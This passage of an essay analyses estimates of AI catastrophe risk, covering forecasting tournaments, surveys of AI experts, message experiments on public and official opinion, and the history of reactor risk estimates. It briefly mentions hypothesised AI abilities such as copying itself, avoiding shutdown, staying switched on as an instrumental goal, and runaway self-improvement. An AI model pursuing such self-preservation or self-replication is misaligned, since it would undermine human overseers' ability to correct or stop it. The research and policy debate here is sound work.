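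Splitting a forecast into steps can also mislead. As titotal recalls, in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. The stages were probably not independent, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next, so multiplying the chances gave too low a figure. Estimates that split the path to an AI catastrophe into a chain of steps have the same weakness.

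### Judgement and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, without frequencies or a model, a forecaster's past success is not a good enough reason to trust their estimate of AI extinction. They compare this to trusting someone's forecast of an alien landing because that person is excellent at predicting elections. They consider AI extinction about as far as an alien landing from anything forecasters have practised on.

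Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument about two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports what she knows. The other never goes below 1%, so he exaggerates every risk smaller than that. To be 95% sure that she outscores him, one would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by at most one percentage point. If the floor is *ε*, the number needed grows as 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic rule and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

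That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets luck outweigh skill. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. On otherwise identical assumptions, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Large errors can be detected with even fewer. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If the 1% figures had been right, that would occur only about 5% of the time. Exaggeration can therefore be detected, though it takes many questions. Such a test could not show whether a forecaster who is good at predicting other rare events is also good at predicting AI catastrophe, so the argument about dissimilar events has to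 be the main one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is world-changing are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Scoring rules may add to this. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report the high end of their range. More precisely, a footnote in the essay explains, the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, which a few high possibilities can pull well above the middle. However, the average is the right figure for cost-benefit analysis, because the expected loss depends on it.

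### What the tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, with 169 participants, is still the most thorough attempt to find out what careful judgement can achieve in estimating such risks. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about eight times the median superforecaster's figure, and members of each group also disagreed widely. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

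Participants were paid to argue for months but barely changed their estimates, perhaps partly because of how they argued. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and former participants describe slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates. The sample was also lopsided, since about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority.

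The institute's follow-up project in 2023 removed some of these excuses by putting 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics together for eight weeks, with video calls as well as written discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute found that by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. Those three had changed their minds about the world's response, which is a reason to state policy assumptions separately.

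Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their forecasts over a thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving 40% and the sceptics 30% to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

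Evidence that would settle this dispute would be valuable but may be slow to arrive. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to narrow their disagreement by about 5%.

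Since then, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have become known. Some concerned AI, including three about scores on standard tests and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of these four questions, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

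| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. This weakens the 2024 essay's advice that anyone who gives weight to these estimates should prefer the forecasting experts' to the AI experts'. It does not prove the AI experts right about extinction, because AI can advance quickly without causing it. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen. They forecast $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50,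 but the actual price in 2024 was $7.50.

Individual forecasters easily beat educated members of the public, and taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but neither the individuals nor the median beat a formula that extended the current trend. Aggregating forecasts therefore helps, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts, at least on questions where people's errors partly cancel out.

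Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk, which is the most important result for policy. An official would have learned almost nothing about whom to believe about 2100 by checking who was right about 2025. The participants' accuracy differed so little that a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed, and more questions will have answers in 2030, but for now the record supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

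Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible. But if the format shifted their answers even a hundredth as much as it shifted the graduates', it would affect their estimates more than most of the arguments they exchanged.

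### Whether the sceptical experts know the arguments

Some experts may give low estimates because they have never studied the case for high ones. Field tested this idea in the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about 10% took part. They rated how well they knew ideas in AI safety and in ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read a short, randomly chosen passage and rated the statements again.

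Many experts were unfamiliar with the safety literature. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (The survey's abstract describes the 21% as those who had "heard of" the idea, but its detailed results don't support that.) Those who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

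Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in responses to that claim. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship on AI safety, and they would produce some of the correlation by themselves. Reading a passage about the dangers did not significantly change respondents' views, though only 87 people reached that part of the survey and the passages were short. Because Field asked about agreement with statements rather than probabilities, his survey cannot show whether familiarity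 raises anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

The 2023 project is better evidence on this question, although it had only 22 participants. Its sceptics had spent weeks on the arguments and could restate them, but still put the risk at 0.12%.

### What a government may do about a disputed risk

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument would still hold if forecasting improved, up to a point. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy may not restrict people based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would seriously harm some companies and users, and a guess about the distant future is a poor justification to offer them.

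Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader's comment under their essay asks whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they can know that restrictions would increase it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a fair reason for leaving people alone when the evidence is balanced, but it doesn't show that restrictions would increase the risk. That claim is itself a forecast about AI. The same principle could support restrictions, because a company that builds something that might kill the public is imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably reject that too.

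Another reader objects that AI risk has no natural baseline. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their products controllable partly in order to sell them, so a world with AI and no safety work is too unrealistic to serve as a baseline. This is a good objection to an unconditional p(doom), but it has much less force against a pair of conditional estimates, which compare two policies and don't need a world without precautions.

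*AI as Normal Technology* repeats the case against probabilities and adds the idea of a "speculative" risk, one that further research might show to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI's aims conflict with its makers' and lead to disaster, as speculative, and want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty. Funding that research is sensible, but governments still have to decide what to do in the meantime. An official who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10% should plan for 5% until the research is done. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* doubts there will be much time for research, because it expects AI to begin improving itself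 in a runaway loop within two to ten years.

Kapoor and Narayanan's most recent statement is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal government process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, which seems to leave more room for restrictions than the 2024 essay did. They still prefer resilience, such as better cyber defences for hospitals and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, because they argue that restricting the best models would gain only a few months before others caught up.

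They support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Their objection therefore applies to licensing and stricter policies, but hardly at all to transparency rules and audits. These are also cheaper, so their supporters have less need for an exact probability estimate.

### Accuracy, perceived credibility and legitimacy

People who call an estimate "credible" may mean that it matches the real chance of the event (accuracy), that listeners believe it (perceived credibility), or that a government could fairly cite it to the people a law would burden (legitimacy). Nobody can yet establish the accuracy of any long-range estimate of AI catastrophe, but people believe some of them anyway.

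News reports repeat Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% because he is a Nobel laureate and helped to invent the technology. His standing makes the estimate seem more credible than he claims it is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that he told CNN anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Listeners also supply their own meaning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that her own figure of 15% made her an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, and they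 worry that officials turn numbers that began as vague fears back into vague fears. (Their remark implies that an optimist's figure would be nearer 0.015%, so even they find a number useful for saying what they mean.)

An estimate can have political effects simply because people find it credible, whether or not it is accurate. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks the danger is real, because lawmakers can act without proof of accuracy, which may never come. It is also worrying, because a confident, well-placed expert could sway a legislature just as much with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. For example, a very low estimate from a famous scientist can stop a law that people need.

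An estimate that a law's supporters find credible may not be enough if opponents think the law illegitimate. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who fought California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so because they found its justification unconvincing and thought the state was exceeding its authority. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish the process and evidence behind a forecast. They praise the persuasion tournament for doing so and think policymakers should ignore bare averages from surveys. Even if officials cannot check whether 3% is right, they can check the published reasons for it and show them to the people who will have to obey the law.

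## Experiments and surveys: do risk estimates move the public or officials?

An estimate that people find credible can make a policy more feasible only if it also influences the public or officials. On the feasibility view, the estimate makes readers more worried, their worry leads them to support a policy, and officials respond either to those voters or to the estimate itself. Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but seldom with a probability of catastrophe. Most experiments have given people stories about how AI might go wrong, and a few have given them a forecast date or told them that scientists agree.

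### Reading about AI catastrophe

The best way to test whether a message changes opinions is to choose its readers at random and then ask everyone the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this with news headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the effects of fearful and hopeful articles. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of expert forecasts of when AI would take people's jobs, in an experiment described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, but they also gave one group a packet of warnings. The table also includes the reading test from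 Field's survey of AI experts.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Change in perceived risk | Change in policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February–June 2024 | 10,800 people in the US and UK, in three experiments | Stories: five headlines on existential risk, on present harms or on benefits, or no headlines | AI seemed more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another | Measured, but not given in the article |
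| Johanna | 1,200 Americans | Story: a fearful, hopeful or mixed article on AI catastrophe, compared with a control group | After the fearful article, 9% rather than 2% chose the highest of seven risk levels | All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator |
| Menon and Zhang, March 2024, as reported by UC Merced | 2,440 US adults | Number: a forecast that AI would threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast | Worry about job loss rose when the three forecast groups were combined | None found |
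| Hou and colleagues, January–May 2026 | 97 US residents | Story: excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks | Views of AI's effect on society worsened; no clear result on loss of control | Not asked |
| Field | 87 AI experts | Story: one of three warnings about technology, or a neutral news article | None found | Not asked |

None of these experiments varied an expert's estimated probability of catastrophe while keeping the rest of the message the same, so they can't show whether readers react differently to 20% than to 2%.

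Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. They found no consistent evidence for the complaint. In one experiment, the headlines about extinction may have made present harms seem less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this effect did not reappear in their largest experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

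The headlines' effect on beliefs about catastrophe is less clear. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question conflated the likelihood of an event with its impact. Someone can become more certain that AI *could* kill everyone without thinking it more likely that it will. When their last experiment repeated the question with a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing many outcomes at once. The two later experiments asked separately about likelihood within ten years, but the article quantifies the effects on likelihood only for present harms.

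Hou and colleagues' result is strongest on whether AI is good or bad for society, a question they asked in the same words before and after participants read the warnings. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, favored a real change in answers over no change by about 147,000 to 1. Participants also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but that result is less secure. The questions about safety testing changed between the two rounds, in the same way for everyone, and this alone could have produced the shift. It would have helped to compare these participants with the other 718, who answered the same questions after reading neutral texts about AI, but Hou and colleagues compared the readers of the warnings only with their own earlier answers.

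### From worry to support for a policy

Johanna's experiment is the only one in the table with a reported rise in support for an AI policy. Participants were asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Of the three articles, the fearful one raised perceived risk the most. Average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, which described promising efforts to reduce the danger, but the differences in support between the articles could have been chance. Participants who expected regulation to work were more likely to support it, and that expectation seemed to matter even more than fear. Fear mattered most for support of a six-month pause in AI development.

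Johanna tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. A commenter also pointed out that each tone had only one article, so other differences between the articles could explain the results.

If the finding about effectiveness holds up, it gives forecasters another reason to publish conditional estimates, which show how much a law would help. An experiment comparing the effects of conditional estimates with those of a plain p(doom) would be cheap to run, and it would test what risk estimates do more directly than any experiment in the table.

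By contrast, Menon and Zhang's forecasts made people more worried about losing jobs to technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more credible than a claim that AI would replace them within two years. Johanna's readers likewise found the fearful article less credible than the others. Some people may therefore be less likely to believe an honest warning the more urgent it is, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the danger is close.

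The null result on policy doesn't rule out a small effect. If the four groups were about equal in size, the experiment would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.13 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). The result also may not apply to extinction risk, because losing a job is a different kind of threat and people disagreed about basic income long before anyone forecast the arrival of advanced AI.

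A message can make a danger feel closer without much increasing support for policies to address it. In two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a story with an AI system about how a disaster would affect their own lives. One experiment was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding, and the other was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story about the same issue, the exercise made the danger feel closer by nearly the same amount in both, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But it raised policy support by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Compared with writing about something unrelated, it raised support for science funding by only 0.10, which could have been chance.

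Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected satellite security to produce larger effects because it divides people less. They also changed the policy questions between the two experiments, partly to leave more room for answers to rise, so measurement may explain part of the gap. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but together they show fairly clearly that research on it cannot predict how many people will support a law by measuring only how worried they are.

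### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate researchers have studied a related kind of message for much longer. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model. Many people underestimate how many climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, and a message that 97% of these scientists agree corrects this. According to the model, people then become surer that climate change is real and caused by humans, and more worried about it, and these changes make them more supportive of public action.

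Messages about scientific consensus change people's estimates of that consensus much more than their own beliefs. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food. The messages raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief in the facts by only 0.12. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, published in 2024 by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, found a similar pattern among 10,527 participants. The standard message reduced misperceptions of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations and raised beliefs about climate change by between 0.06 and 0.10. Worry rose by 0.05, too little to rule out chance, and the message had no direct effect on support for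 public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

In both sets of results, about a fifth of the effect on perceived agreement carries through to belief. If the same share of the effect on belief carried through to policy, support would rise by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to bring an evenly divided electorate to just under 51% support. An experiment would need nearly 40,000 people in each group to detect that reliably. The 27-country test would probably have missed any effect below about 0.07 standard deviations, so its null result makes a large effect on policy unlikely but doesn't rule out a tiny one.

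Advocates of AI regulation have a weaker message because experts disagree too much about AI catastrophe to produce a consensus figure like 97%. Advocates could truthfully say that most of Field's respondents wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, but not that the respondents agreed on how large those risks are.

Claims of scientific agreement can also promote AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes two experiments that applied the gateway model to beneficial uses of AI. The messages raised support for AI research indirectly, by making people think scientists agreed, which made them more favourable and more hopeful. A message about danger that worked the same way would have to compete with messages like these.

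### The evening at Harvard

The Harvard audience whose median estimate was already between 40% and 60% answered the same questions again at the end of the event, on 11 March 2026. It had heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

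They could match the answers of 89 people, about half of those present. Of these, 29 moved to a higher range of probabilities, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The median rose to the 60–80% range, and the mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nearly everyone had already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

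The survey cannot show that the arguments caused the change, because it had no control group. Nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour with a sceptical speaker, or on seeing the questions a second time. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after a talk that argued for one, though the poll was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, so its reaction is a poor guide to that of people who would not have attended. Soares was promoting the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the report on its effect. His involvement doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study with a control group.

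The results by prior knowledge are more informative than the average. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. All the groups had started with similar estimates, but by the end people who knew more tended to give lower ones, so the newcomers were not just catching up with arguments the others already knew. The newcomers' confidence also rose the most. They may have heard a strong case but not yet the best replies to it. This is tentative because the sample had so few experts, but an official who first hears the arguments in a single briefing would be in the same position.

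The Harvard survey has an advantage over most of the others because its probability question asked people to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded". The answers therefore come close to estimates of the risk if no new policies are enacted. The survey did not ask people to estimate the risk under any policy, or whether they would support one.

### Wide support and little urgency

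Regulation of AI was already popular in 2023. In a poll of 2,444 US adults that year, reported in Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*, an estimated 51% supported a temporary pause on some AI development and 25% opposed it. When asked whether AI should be regulated, 70% said yes and 21% said no. Few people expected AI to cause extinction within ten years, but more expected it within fifty. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

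Likely voters still favored AI safety rules in June 2026. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,007 likely voters from 10 and 11 June. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. These results don't show a trend, because the 2023 polls asked different questions and one of them covered all adults rather than likely voters. The 86% figure also gives little idea of how many voters would accept slower growth or more expensive services for the sake of safety, because an off switch sounds like common sense and respondents give up nothing by supporting it.

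In polls, majorities already supported AI regulation and even a pause by 2023. This is a problem for the simplest version of the feasibility view, in which estimates make laws possible by winning over the public, because the public was already mostly won over. But people did not see AI as urgent. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Voters can support a law on AI and still choose candidates for entirely different reasons, in which case legislators lose little by ignoring that support.

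Warnings of extinction do not seem to be a good way to create urgency. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

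Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result in three ways: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test can't distinguish between them. It also measured which messages people preferred, not whether their opinions changed. A message can come last out of 18 and still persuade, as Johanna's readers suggest, and people are not always good at predicting what will move them. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and some of them work for organisations that do so professionally, so they have a reason to look for effective messages but no obvious reason to find that warnings of extinction fail.

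If they are right, campaigners could build pressure for AI laws with stories about jobs and children, without ever mentioning a probability of extinction. Risk estimates might still matter when somebody has to decide what the law should contain, because a law written to protect jobs or children would not necessarily address loss of control.

### What officials do with evidence

Officials have little time and are influenced by advisers and party leaders, so the public's reactions are a poor guide to theirs. Experiments that tested officials, though on other subjects, are more relevant and provide some of the best evidence for the feasibility view.

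*How Research Affects Policy* (Jonas Hjort and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. They valued large studies more than small ones. In another, telling randomly chosen mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax, made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. This is much stronger evidence than any of the message experiments because it measured policy adoption rather than survey answers.

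The information raised *q*, the chance of enactment, by ten points, more than the five assumed in the worked example. This Brazilian result shows that officials sometimes act on evidence, but it would be rash to expect the same increase for AI. A mayor can try reminder letters at little cost, few people have a reason to oppose them, and the research had measured whether they work. A licence for training powerful AI is expensive and controversial, and nobody has measured how much risk it would remove.

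Officials can also misread evidence. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers, practitioners and researchers gave more weight to good news about a programme's effects than to bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. If officials treat risk estimates the same way, they will discount the frightening ones, but they will also treat a rough guess of 10% much like a careful measurement of 10%, which would strengthen the influence of a high estimate. The study covered news about whether programmes worked, though, so it is a guess that officials would react to news of a danger in the same way.

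The best evidence on the effect of probabilities themselves comes from national security. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, a 2017 article by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, reports on security professionals who were given hypothetical decisions with the chances stated either as numbers or in words such as "likely". Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information first, contrary to a common worry that numbers look more scientific than they are and make leaders reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate the chances themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who estimated badly.

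This caution could push an official who is thinking about AI in either direction. The official might want to slow the race to superintelligence if they see the race as the gamble, or ask for another report if they see a ban as the gamble. In both cases, numerical estimates would probably increase demand for monitoring and research, which are also the policies that sceptics of the estimates find easiest to accept.

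Surveys about AI show officials' views more clearly than the reasons for them. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local policymakers in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Most supported federal oversight of AI. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt they didn't know enough to make decisions about AI.

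Between the surveys, ChatGPT was released and there was a great deal of news about AI, including expert warnings. Hatz and colleagues did not test a risk estimate, and their design could not separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of seeing the technology. Still, officials who say they know too little could learn more, and several of the experiments on the public found larger effects among people new to a subject.

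Campaigners have tried to fill that gap by briefing lawmakers in person. ControlAI, a British group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, briefed more than 70 lawmakers in the UK. It reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025) that few of them were well informed about the risks when it met them. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

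These figures show that a small group can get a hearing and win public support from politicians. They don't show how much the expert warnings contributed. A briefing combines the warning with a personal conversation and a request for support. Lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who don't, and some signatories may have already agreed before the briefing. ControlAI also had a reason to present its work as successful, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's party.

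None of this work tests whether a stated estimate of AI risk changes a legislator's vote. A researcher could test this by sending randomly chosen legislators a short note before a vote on an AI bill, with the estimated risk if the bill passes and if it fails. The other legislators would get a note of the same length without the estimates. Legislators talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the comparison group, and the experiment would understate it.

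Sample size would also be a problem. If votes were otherwise evenly split, an experiment on all 435 members of the US House of Representatives would have a good chance of detecting the note's effect only if it changed the vote by at least about 13 percentage points. An experiment on the roughly 7,400 state legislators could detect an effect of about 3 points, but they vote on different bills in 50 states. An effect of one or two points could decide a close vote, but either experiment would probably miss it.

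## How risk estimates for reactors, asteroids, climate and pandemics reached policy

Governments have had decades to respond to risk estimates for reactor accidents, asteroid impacts, climate change and pandemics. All four cases are well documented. For each, one can date the estimate, the event that drew attention to the danger and the eventual rule, and ask whether the estimate or the event led to the rule.

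### How research and events reach a legislature

Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how American officials use research, argued in 1977 that they seldom look up a finding and act on it, and more often use research to work out what kind of problem they have. Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, thinks the second use is probably far more common, though people who work with officials tend to expect the first.

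Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven ways of using research, three of which matter here. Direct use is an official decision that rests on a particular finding, as when engineers set the height of a dyke from a flood estimate. In conceptual use, a finding changes how officials or the public understand a problem, but no decision rests on it. Symbolic use is citing a finding to defend a position one already holds. Outsiders often find it hard to tell these uses apart, since a minister who cites a report may have been persuaded by it or may have sought it out to support an existing view.

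The political scientist John Kingdon explained why laws pass when they do in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Experts may work on a proposal for years while no politician cares about the problem, and a government may want to act when nobody has a workable proposal. A law becomes likely during the usually short periods when all three come together, which Kingdon called policy windows.

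A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda, can open such a window. Campaigners also talk about the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without voters punishing them. It is named after Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, an American think tank. The idea is popular but hard to test, because people usually infer where the window is from which laws pass.

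An estimate should come before the law it supports on both the adoption view and the feasibility view, so that order alone can't show which is right. If the adoption view is right, governments may sometimes pass safety laws, but not because of the estimates. Little should happen until there is a disaster or a cheap new remedy, and the law should then be much the same as if nobody had published a number. If the feasibility view is right, there should be some political movement before the disaster, such as hearings or budgets, and the law should contain something that came from the estimate.

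Kingdon's account suggests that governments act when an event prompts them to, and that earlier work determines what they do. That would favour the feasibility view, though in a weaker form than campaigners might like.

### Reactors: a number the regulator disowned

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it wanted to show that serious accidents were very unlikely. A 2016 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation in 1975, describes how hard this was. A 1957 report had estimated the damage a severe accident could do but gave no reassuring probability. A 1965 update found that the newer, larger reactors could do even more damage, and the AEC decided not to publish it. A contractor then calculated that the chance of a catastrophic accident was between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion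 a year, the lower of which means a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of atomic energy, asked to see the unpublished update. The agency refused, but it committed to a new study and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. Rasmussen warned at the start that the data might be too limited for accurate results.

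His team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failed system and works backwards to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused the failure. The diagrams let the team combine the probabilities of small failures, for which it had some data, to estimate the probability of a large accident that had never happened.

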